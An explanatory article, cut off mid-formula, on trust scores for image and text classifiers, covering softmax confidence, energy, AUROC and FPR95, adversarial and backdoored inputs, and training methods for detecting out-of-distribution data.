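# Trust in out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs compared with clean data in neural networks

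## What a trust score measures and how the comparison is made

In machine learning, a *trust score* is a number computed for one input to a neural network that should be higher when the network's answer is more reliable. Engineers want such scores because a network returns an answer to every input, including inputs unrelated to its training data. Some methods derive the score from the network's output probabilities. Others measure how close the input is to the training data or how stable the answer is when the input changes slightly, and a smaller group calculates trust from the quality of the evidence behind the answer. Researchers who test these methods usually find that inputs like the training data score higher than unfamiliar inputs and inputs altered to cause an error. Several methods do not show this pattern, and some reverse it. How informative the pattern is depends on what the score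 measures and how the researchers set up the comparison.

### From an input to an answer

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write such a network as a chain of functions,

$$f(x) = F_n(F_{n-1}(\dots F_2(F_1(x)))),$$

in which each layer $F_i$ transforms the numbers that the layer before it produced, starting from the pixel values $x$. The values inside the chain are the network's *features*. Nobody picks them by hand. Training adjusts the layers until errors on labelled examples shrink, and it favours features that help to tell the training classes apart.

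The last layer turns the features into one number per class, the *logits* $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, logits of 5, 2 and 1 become probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, and people often call that probability the network's confidence.

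The probabilities cover only the classes on the list and always add up to 1, so the network cannot return "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that learned only cats and dogs and then receives an image of an airplane. If the airplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may misclassify it with high confidence. The exponential in the formula adds to the problem by turning a small lead among the logits into a large lead among the probabilities (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the winning digit received an average probability of 91%.

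### Clean, unfamiliar and altered inputs

A *clean* input comes from the same distribution as the training data and is unaltered. A digit from the MNIST test set is clean for a network trained on the MNIST training set, even though the network has never seen that digit. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, including airplanes, birds and trucks. A photograph of an apple is OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10, an example given in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of detection methods.

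A *corrupted* input has damage that wasn't designed to fool the network, such as blur in a photograph of a dog. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) use software to apply fifteen types of noise, blur, weather effect and digital artefact, each at five levels of severity, to photographs from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes.

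An *adversarial* input also starts from a clean one, but here somebody chooses the alteration to make the network answer wrongly, and keeps it small. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the alteration in one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training reduces, $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises the loss, and the formula moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in its direction. In the standard illustration, which *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprints, the network classifies a clean picture of a panda as a gibbon after the alteration. For their ImageNet demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit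 image can record.

Such tiny changes matter because they add up. If a unit in the network multiplies $n$ pixel values by weights of average size $m$, shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction moves the unit's output by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no single pixel changes visibly. The network can also be confident in its wrong answers. With a larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

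Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness to corruption as the average accuracy over corruptions $c$ as they occur in the world, $\mathbb{E}_{c}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$. They define robustness to attack as the accuracy under the worst alteration $\delta$ within a budget $b$, $\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta) = y)$. An adversarial input therefore depends on the network it targets, while a corruption such as fog is the same for every network.

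To use a *backdoor patch*, an attacker must first poison the training data so that the network learns to link a fixed mark with a wrong answer. The mark then works on new images without further calculation. In *BadNets* (2017), researchers pasted a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and a backdoored network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoored networks were about as accurate on clean images as a network trained on clean data, so ordinary validation would not have exposed them.

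### New classes and new appearances

OOD inputs differ from the training data in largely unrelated ways. *Semantic shift* introduces classes that the network never learned, while *covariate shift* changes how the inputs look but keeps the classes the same. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines both formally. Under semantic shift, the training and test data share no labels. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \neq P_{\text{test}}(x)$, but the right label for a given image does not, $P_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = P_{\text{test}}(y \mid x)$.

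*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as independent. For a driving system with no bicycle category, a bicycle is a semantic shift, a familiar street at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both. Many published comparisons mix the two because the easiest way to get OOD images is to use a different dataset. Street-view house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in subject, texture, colour and composition, so a low score for them may be due entirely to how the images look, not to the new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* is an attempt to remove that ambiguity by using images of new classes that otherwise look much like the old ones.

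Researchers disagree on whether covariate shift counts as OOD. Li and colleagues include it, but Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry dog is still in-distribution for a network trained to recognize dogs, because "dog" is one of its classes. Their formal definition also counts a distribution as OOD only if nearly all of its mass lies where the training distribution has almost none, so imperfect overlap is not enough. Under the broader usage, where any change of distribution qualifies, the blurry dog is both OOD and corrupted. Karunanayake and colleagues place adversarial inputs on the covariate axis, at the end nearest to clean data, because an altered image of a panda still shows a panda and only the network's output has changed.

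Papers also grade semantic shift as *near* or *far*. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. They could not separate near from far by meaning for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, so they sorted datasets by how well existing detectors did on each. Lower detector performance on near-OOD data for ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the datasets were sorted.

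### Three different things called trust

In this literature, "trust" refers to at least three quantities. The first is the chance that the answer is right. The second is conformity, or how closely the input resembles the training data. The third is support, or whether the answer is based on reliable evidence, which depends on the input and on the quality of the network's training data and labels.

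A network can classify inputs correctly even when they do not conform to its training distribution. *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies fifteen corruptions to the MNIST test digits, at strengths that leave them legible to a person. A simple network classified 99.22% of the clean digits correctly and 98.26% of the digits with shot noise, the grain caused by the discrete nature of light. Because the noisy digits all depart from the training distribution, a score that tracks conformity should fall for them, while a score that tracks correctness should barely change. Other corruptions reduced accuracy far more. It fell to 56.33% when the digits were off-centre, so a low score would have been appropriate for many of those answers.

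A network can also misclassify clean inputs. The network with 99.22% accuracy misread 78 of the 10,000 clean digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network misread 1.69% of its clean test digits, and its average confidence in those wrong answers was 86%. Some misread digits are no doubt oddly written, and a method that measures distance to typical examples may well give them low scores. But they still come from the training distribution, so a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs would flag none of them.

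The stop sign with the Post-it note shows why support should be considered separately. The backdoored network was trained on signs with such a mark and a false label, so a patched sign conforms to the training data, and the network's confidence is also high. The fault is in the training data, and comparing the sign with that data won't reveal it unless something also records that part of the data is unreliable. Methods that try to record this usually express trust as an *opinion*, which splits one unit of mass into belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

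Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) argue in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning* that nobody should trust predictions on anomalous inputs, because these inputs do not fit the training distribution. This inference from conformity to correctness is safe under pure semantic shift, where the correct class is not among the network's options and any answer it returns is wrong. Under covariate shift, distrusting these predictions is sensible when errors have serious consequences, but it would mean rejecting most of the 98.26% of answers that are correct.

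Scores that look alike can serve different purposes. *Calibration* adjusts a network's confidence so that, among clean inputs given 80% confidence, about 80% of the answers are right. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) proposed ODIN, which also rescales the softmax probabilities, but to widen the gap between clean and OOD inputs. One of its steps divides the logits by a constant as large as 1,000. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, dividing by 1,000 lowers the top probability from 0.936 to 0.334. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that such scores are close to $1/N$ for $N$ classes and may no longer be meaningful as confidences. They can still rank inputs usefully.

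Li and colleagues argue, more harshly, that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor the distance between features measures whether an input came from another distribution, and that no adjustment of the formula will change this. Uncertainty reflects doubt about which known label to assign, and distance reflects how unusual the input looks to a network that learned to separate known classes. Their objection concerns conformity, so a score that fails their test could still be a decent guide to which answers are wrong.

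### A trust measure that needs the answer key

One well-known measure has trust in its name and yet cannot score a new input. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, start from the intuition that people lose trust in someone who is confidently wrong, and also in someone who is right but hesitant. For a question $x$, a network's answer $y$ with confidence $C$, and the true answer $z$, they define *question-answer trust* as

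$$Q_z(x,y) = \begin{cases} C^{\alpha} & \text{if } y = z \\ (1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if } y \neq z \end{cases}$$

With both exponents at 1, the value they used, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.9 and a wrong answer at 90% confidence scores 0.1. Raising $\beta$ to 2 would lower the wrong answer's score to 0.01, which might suit a medical application where a confident error does great harm.

Choosing between the formula's two branches requires knowing the true answer, so the score is a way to audit a network on labelled test questions. Wong and colleagues did this with 2,500 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, was right on 75.6% of them, with an average confidence of 0.887 when right and 0.565 when wrong. Weighting the two cases by frequency gives $0.756 \times 0.887 + 0.244 \times 0.435 \approx 0.78$, in line with the reported overall score of 0.776. The smaller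 MobileNet-V2 was less confident in its mistakes, at 0.493, but made more of them and scored 0.739.

Using this measure to compare clean and OOD inputs would partly determine the result in advance. Under semantic shift, none of the network's possible answers is correct, so the measure scores every input as an error. The gap between the groups would reflect the researchers' labels as well as the network's behaviour.

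### Ranking, AUROC and FPR95

A proper trust score has to work without the true label. Studies usually find that trust scores tend to rank clean inputs above abnormal ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel use the word "tends" when they report this for softmax confidence. Some abnormal inputs can still outscore clean ones, and the finding does not imply a fixed score that all abnormal inputs must fall below.

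The standard measure of this tendency is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen clean input scores higher than a randomly chosen abnormal one. A value of 1 means every clean input scores higher than every abnormal one, and 0.5 means the score separates them no better than guessing. Below 0.5, abnormal inputs mostly score higher.

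Take three clean inputs with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three OOD inputs with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. They form nine pairs. The clean inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all three OOD inputs, and the one at 0.6 beats two of them, so 8 of the 9 pairs are in order and the AUROC is 0.89. One OOD input, at 0.7, nevertheless outscores a clean one. The "area" in the name comes from sliding a threshold down through the scores and recording the share of each group that lies above it:

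| Threshold | Clean inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.75 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.65 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.20 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Plotting the share of clean inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted gives a staircase, and the area under it is again 8/9.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring all six or dividing each by ten leaves it unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel report an AUROC of 0.90 for telling the earlier noise images from clean digits, even though the noise images received an average confidence of 91%, because most clean digits scored higher still. AUROC can also be high when the average scores differ only slightly, so a paper that gives only averages doesn't show how much the groups overlap.

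Anyone who acts on a score has to pick a threshold. *FPR95* is the share of abnormal inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of clean inputs. With only three clean inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all three. The threshold then has to be 0.6 or lower, so the OOD input at 0.7 is also accepted and the rate is at least one in three.

A score can have a good AUROC and a poor FPR95. Liang and colleagues tested plain softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network, using cropped TinyImageNet photographs as the OOD inputs. The AUROC was 0.953, but the threshold that kept 95% of clean images also let in 34.7% of the OOD ones. For a network trained on the related 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, with random Gaussian noise as the OOD inputs, the AUROC was 0.818 and the FPR95 was 95.4%. At that threshold, noise passed about as often as clean images, although the clean image scored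 higher in about four out of five pairs of one clean image and one noise image. Which threshold makes sense in practice depends on how harmful false alarms are and how common abnormal inputs are, and neither measure accounts for these.

Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, which gives the definition of FPR95 above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their "FPR at 95% TPR" is the share of *clean* inputs that a detector rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that swapping the classes leaves AUROC unchanged if the sign of the score is also flipped, because the chance that $S > E$ is the chance that $-E > -S$. The swap can change FPR95, however. If the middle OOD score in the example were 0.65 instead of 0.4, FPR95 would be 67% under the first convention, because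 a threshold that accepts all three clean inputs would also accept two of the three OOD inputs. It would be 33% under the second, because a threshold that catches all three OOD inputs would reject one of the three clean inputs.

Which inputs count as clean and which as OOD matters at least as much. Zhang and colleagues run a *full-spectrum* version of their benchmark, which counts blurred and otherwise shifted images of known classes as clean. A method that gives a blurred image of a dog a low score loses points in this version, but the same score would be correct in a study that counts covariate shift as OOD.

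## Scores taken from the output probabilities

The trust scores that need the least extra computation reduce the logits $z_k$ or the softmax probabilities $p_k$, which a classifier computes anyway, to a single number. Engineers can add such a score to a trained network without retraining it or using its training data.

### Maximum probability, entropy and energy

The simplest choice is the network's confidence, or *maximum softmax probability*:

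$$S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k p_k$$

It ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. *Entropy* takes that into account:

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and rises to $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely, so a trust score uses its negative. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but their entropies are 0.69 and 1.04.

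The *energy score* skips softmax and works on the logits directly. *Catalyst* (2026), which builds a detector on top of it, defines it as

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Higher values mean a more familiar input. Some papers flip the sign, so that low energy is normal.

The energy score keeps information that softmax throws away. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 5, 2 and 1 and logits of 4, 1 and 0 both give a top probability of 0.936. Their energy scores are 5.07 and 4.07. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison of detection methods on images of plant disease, gives this lost magnitude as the reason for replacing maximum probability with energy. The two scores are closely related, as Ray and Srivastava (2026) note in *VOLTA*, citing the 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues that proposed energy for this purpose:

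$$\log S_{\text{max}}(x) = \max_k z_k - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

If an unfamiliar input lowers the largest logit and the energy score by the same amount, the two changes cancel and the maximum probability does not change.

### Lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel are the origin of the finding that OOD inputs tend to get a lower maximum probability. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, their paper also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection". They trained ordinary classifiers, ran them on their own test sets and on data from elsewhere, and compared the maximum probabilities. The experiments covered images and several kinds of text:

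| Training data | OOD inputs | AUROC | Average confidence on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 0.91 | 56% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST | Typeface characters | 0.85 | 92% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 0.95 | 62% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 0.75 | 65% |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 0.80 | 81% |
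| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 0.61 | 93% |

Clean inputs scored higher in every row, but the gap varied a lot. The last two rows come from a network that labels each word with its part of speech. Weblogs are closer in style to newspaper text than tweets are, and on weblogs the score did little better than guessing. The averages are hard to compare across rows. The film-review network chooses between only two answers, so its top probability cannot fall below 50%, and an average of 62% is close to that minimum.

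A plausible reason for the pattern is that an unfamiliar image usually shows only some of the features of any one class, so no logit is much higher than the rest. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) describe far-OOD images this way in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller network than ResNet-50, five times on each of three datasets and tested it under the OpenOOD protocol. Their results for standard training use entropy as the score because it beat maximum probability on separate validation data. The AUROC was 0.882 on near-OOD and 0.910 on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, and 0.835 and 0.912 for a 200-class version of ImageNet. For CIFAR-100 it was 0.809 and 0.805, so OpenOOD's far-OOD images were no easier to detect than its near-OOD ones.

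Whether energy improves on maximum probability depends on the network. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* reports an improvement without retraining, and Ray and Srivastava cite work from 2019 in which the largest logit alone consistently beat maximum probability on large datasets. *MARVEL* (2026) found the opposite in a network with its own training method for medical images. Maximum probability reached AUROCs of 0.909, 0.852 and 0.917 on three medical datasets, and the AUROCs for energy were roughly 0.02 to 0.07 lower. The FPR95 of maximum probability was still between 21% and 41%.

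### Doubt about known classes

A low maximum probability can mean that an input is unfamiliar, or that it is a clean input that the network finds hard to classify. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores, including maximum probability, on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes, using eight OOD datasets. Maximum probability separated correctly classified clean images from OOD images with an AUROC of 0.907, but the AUROC was 0.677 for misclassified clean images. For a network with 76% accuracy, the AUROC over all clean images would be about 0.85.

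The choice of clean images can change a published result considerably. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their clean group as the correctly classified test examples in one place and as all test examples in another. Leaving out the misclassified examples makes the score look better because it removes many of the hardest clean inputs.

Maximum probability is sensitive to whether the network's answer is correct, which makes it useful for catching mistakes. Krumpl and colleagues found that it separated right from wrong answers on clean images with an AUROC of 0.848. GRAM, a score built from statistics of the inner layers, did no better than guessing (0.500), yet it separated clean from OOD images equally well whether the network had classified the clean ones correctly or not (0.897 in both cases). GRAM tracks how well an input conforms to the training data, while maximum probability also reflects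 whether the answer is correct. Ray and Srivastava cite research by Xia and Bouganis that found the same trade-off in many other methods, which beat maximum probability at OOD detection but are worse at picking out misclassified clean inputs.

Output scores also miss any difference between images that the last layer discards. This layer computes the logits by multiplying the features $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, and *CORE* (2026) points out that $Wh$ reflects only the part of the features that lies along the directions the classifier uses. Two images that differ only in the remaining part have identical logits, and therefore the same maximum probability, entropy and energy, even if one is a typical training image and the other is unlike anything in the training set. The earlier example, in which an airplane shares the feature that separates cats from dogs, is one case of this. *CORE* expects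 the problem to be worst for near-OOD images, since they are the most likely to produce confident logits.

Both the training data and the training recipe affect how well these scores work. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) claims that output scores lose much of their power when all the training images come from a single domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection, and that this doesn't show on CIFAR and ImageNet because their classes are so varied. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, OOD detection averaged over all 21 scores improved as accuracy rose to 76%, the level reached by the original ResNet-50 recipe, and declined slightly beyond that. They attribute the decline to strong regularisation, for instance MixUp, which trains on blends of two images. Such regularisation narrows the range of the largest logits, so those of clean and OOD inputs overlap more. An engineer who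 switches to a more accurate version of the same network may therefore get a less informative trust score.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common kind of network becomes more confident as inputs move away from the training data. A *ReLU* unit outputs its input $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise, which is written $\max(0, t)$.

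The effect is easiest to see in a network without bias terms, the constants that layers usually add to their sums. Doubling the input then doubles the value of every unit, including the logits. If an image has logits of 4, 1 and 0, its top probability is 0.94. Doubling every pixel value gives logits of 8, 2 and 0 and a top probability of 0.997, so the network has become more confident even though the input has moved away from the data. The energy score also fails to flag this input, because it rises from 4.07 to 8.00.

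With bias terms the same thing happens once the input is far enough out. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and for any fixed pattern of on and off the whole network reduces to a linear formula, $f(x) = Vx + a$. There are finitely many patterns, and the inputs that share one form a convex region. Now multiply an input $x$ by an ever larger number $\alpha$. The point $\alpha x$ moves outwards in a straight line, and since it cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, it must eventually stay in one region for good. There the logit of class $k$ is

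$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k,$$

where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows with $\alpha$, while the constants $a_k$ stay fixed. Its probability therefore approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

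When the logits are divided by a constant, as in ODIN, the top probability still approaches 1 as the input is scaled up, but this takes a larger multiplier. In the network without biases, dividing the logits by 1,000 and multiplying the input by 1,000 gives the original probabilities. Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training points. Far from the data, those logits approach the same value, so every class gets a probability near $1/K$.

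Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test how much this limit matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise images until a network reached 99.9% confidence. The median multiplier was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, which takes most of the images out of the valid range. When they moved the pixel values back into that range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

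Unlike scaled noise, photographs from other datasets usually received lower confidence than clean images. In the same study, the CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on clean images and between 0.738 and 0.800 on four other image collections, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.87. When the researchers altered noise images to maximise confidence, average confidence on them rose to 1.000 and the AUROC fell to 0.035, which means clean photographs nearly always scored lower than the altered noise. High-confidence regions therefore exist within the valid input range, though ordinary OOD images seldom fall into them.

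### Confidence against attack strength

An adversarial input starts near the training data, so its confidence depends mainly on how far the attacker pushes it past the *decision boundary*, the set of inputs where the two leading classes tie. At a tie, neither class can have a probability above 0.5. A weak attack might change the logits of the earlier image from 4, 1 and 0 to 2.4, 2.5 and 0. The answer is now wrong, and the top probability has fallen from 0.936 to 0.503. If the attacker continues until the logits are 0, 7 and 0, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.998, which is higher than the clean image's top probability. The energy score also falls at first, from 4.07 to 3.19, and then rises to 7.00.

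*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) plots confidence against step size $\epsilon$ for the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues on CIFAR-10. It covers every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image-network designs. As $\epsilon$ grew, average confidence in the answers that remained correct fell. Confidence in wrong answers rose up to a certain $\epsilon$ and then fell, probably because the attack computes its direction only once, at the clean image, and that direction becomes less accurate over longer distances.

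Attacks that take many steps and adjust along the way can reach higher confidence. *Targeted View-Invariant Adversarial Perturbations for 3D Object Recognition* (2024) measured the probability of the attacker's target class. On the images used to build the attack, the average probability rose from 0 without an attack to 0.97 at the study's $\epsilon$ of 5.0. On new images, it was 0.09 at an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 and 0.76 at 10. These averages include failed attacks, so a low average does not show that the successful attacks had low confidence.

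Some attacks, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack, have a setting meant to make the network more confident in the wrong class. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used this attack to bring confidence in the wrong class close to 100%. Raising the setting did not always increase confidence, which was highest on average at a setting of about 1,000.

The clearest comparison with clean data comes from Hein and colleagues, who attacked ordinary networks with up to 80 small gradient steps. They allowed each pixel to change by 0.3 of its range on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets:

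| Training data | Average confidence, clean | Average confidence, adversarial | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.999 | 0.358 |
| House numbers | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.999 | 0.010 |

On CIFAR-10, the clean image scored higher in about 3 of every 100 pairs of clean and adversarial images. These attacks are strong, and their pixel change of 0.1 is far larger than the 0.007 in the panda example. Still, they show that a study may find lower confidence on adversarial inputs because the attacker stopped early.

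Very strong attacks can produce unusually high logits that are not apparent from the softmax probabilities. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (2018) shows adversarial images that ResNet-50 classifies with the same confidence but vastly different logits. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) traces this to limited decimal precision. In single-precision arithmetic, logits of 20, 0 and 0 and logits of 40, 0 and 0 both give a top probability that rounds to exactly 1. The logits still differ, so the paper proposes a threshold on them to detect attacks that have pushed them unusually high. Such a detector flags inputs on which the network appears extremely certain, contrary to the idea that a higher score always deserves more trust.

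### Training for low confidence on abnormal inputs

An ordinary network may give high-confidence predictions wherever training did not constrain its output, so researchers have tried training networks to give low-confidence predictions on abnormal inputs. The results depend on which abnormal inputs they use.

Hein and colleagues' first method fills half of every training batch with smoothed random images and penalises confidence on them. For the CIFAR-10 network, this raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.850 to 0.978. The AUROC for CIFAR-100 photographs went from 0.856 to 0.850, so training on noise did not help with images that look like the training data. The method also failed on noise altered to maximise confidence, where the AUROC was 0.032.

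Their second method makes that alteration during training and penalises confidence on the altered noise. With this training, the AUROC against such noise reached 0.999. The AUROC against adversarial photographs, which were not used in training, also improved. It rose from 0.034 to 0.512 on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing, and from 0.010 to 0.267 on CIFAR-100, where adversarial photographs still usually received higher confidence than clean images. The scaling result also still held, and the CIFAR-100 network needed the same median multiplier, 9.9, with or without this training.

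*TrustGAN* (Du Mas des Bourboux, 2022) replaces fixed noise with images from a second network, the confidence attacker. This network learns to turn random numbers into images that make the classifier confident in any class. Its loss also rewards variety in the images and in the classifier's predictions for them. For each batch, *TrustGAN* trains the attacker, then trains the classifier to give every class a probability of $1/n$ on the generated images, and finally trains the classifier on real labelled data. It occasionally reuses an older version of the attacker so that the classifier does not become vulnerable again to earlier attacks.

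TrustGAN needs no real OOD data, and the data used to test it were new to the classifier. It reduced an MNIST-trained network's average confidence from 0.84 to 0.031 on pictures of clothing and from 0.71 to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 images, on a scale where a uniform guess counts as 0. In a network trained on radio signals, it reduced average confidence on unfamiliar signal types from 0.93 to 0.006. Accuracy on clean data did not fall.

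In one of the three cases, ranking improved less than these averages suggest. At a threshold that kept 90% of the clean digits as correct answers, the ordinary network already accepted only 1.5% of the CIFAR-10 images, so there was little room to improve. For radio signals, the share accepted fell from 60% to zero. Du Mas des Bourboux did not test adversarial inputs. Clothing and photographs are easy to tell from digits, so his results support transfer to clearly different inputs but do not show whether it extends to near-OOD inputs.

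Methods that train on real OOD data can target a more specific contrast between clean and OOD inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes a version for the energy score that separately penalizes clean inputs that score too low and OOD inputs that score too high. The method sets both limits using clean and OOD validation sets, so it needs examples of abnormal inputs before deployment.

*Prior networks* change what the outputs mean. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, interpret the logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities:

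$$\alpha_k = e^{z_k}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}$$

The total $\alpha_0$ describes how concentrated the distribution is, and its logarithm is the energy score. The parameters (100, 100, 100) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a probability of one third. The first set represents high confidence that the input is ambiguous, while the second allows almost any list of class probabilities, which is the intended response to an unfamiliar input. Evidential deep learning uses the same kind of output.

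On clean inputs, training pushes the parameter for the correct class towards 101 and the others towards 1. On abnormal inputs, it pushes them all towards 1. An earlier version measured the distance to these targets with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Malinin and Gales reversed the order of the two distributions in the formula because the original order made the network spread its distribution out where known classes overlap, so ambiguous clean inputs looked unfamiliar. The change cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%.

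The trust score comes from subtracting the average entropy of the possible probability lists from the entropy of their average. A large difference means that the distribution contains many confident lists that contradict each other. Malinin and Gales compared this with the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks:

| Clean data | Abnormal training data | OOD test data | AUROC, ensemble | AUROC, prior network |
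|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.895 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LSUN scenes | 0.932 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.903 | 0.957 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | House numbers | 0.789 | 0.848 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | LSUN scenes | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.765 | 0.578 |

None of the test datasets had been used as abnormal training data, so the gain carried over to new sources in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the network trained with abnormal data did much worse than the ensemble. Malinin and Gales attribute this to a classifier that had not learned CIFAR-100 well and to a poor choice of abnormal data. Both explanations fit the result. The second is a practical difficulty, because people choosing abnormal training data don't know which OOD inputs will appear later.

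Malinin and Gales also trained prior networks on adversarial inputs, with targets that kept the correct class but lowered the concentration. They trained with a one-step attack and tested with a stronger, many-step attack. On CIFAR-10, even adaptive attacks needed far more computation to change the answer without lowering the trust score than they did against ordinary networks. The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-100. All of these attacks limited the change to each pixel, and Malinin and Gales left for future work any attacks that measure the size of a change differently.

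## Scores taken from closeness to the training data

Another family of trust scores measures how close an input is to the training data, in pixel values or in features, to detect unfamiliar inputs that the output probabilities miss. The distance can be absolute, or it can be relative, comparing how close the input is to different classes. This choice largely determines how the scores rate unfamiliar inputs.

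### The Jiang ratio

In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) check the network's answer against the training examples nearest to the input. They call the result "the trust score", but it is called the *Jiang ratio* here to avoid confusion with the general term.

The first step removes outliers from each class. For every training example, the method finds the smallest ball around it that contains $k$ examples of the same class. A large ball means the example has few neighbours from its class, as would probably be true of a dog mislabelled "cat". The method discards the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the largest balls. Jiang and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and chose $\alpha$ by cross-validation on the training data.

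The second step takes a new input $x$ and the network's answer $h$, and finds the nearest class other than $h$, written $\tilde{h}$. The score is

$$\xi(x) = \frac{d(x, \hat{H}_{\tilde{h}})}{d(x, \hat{H}_{h})},$$
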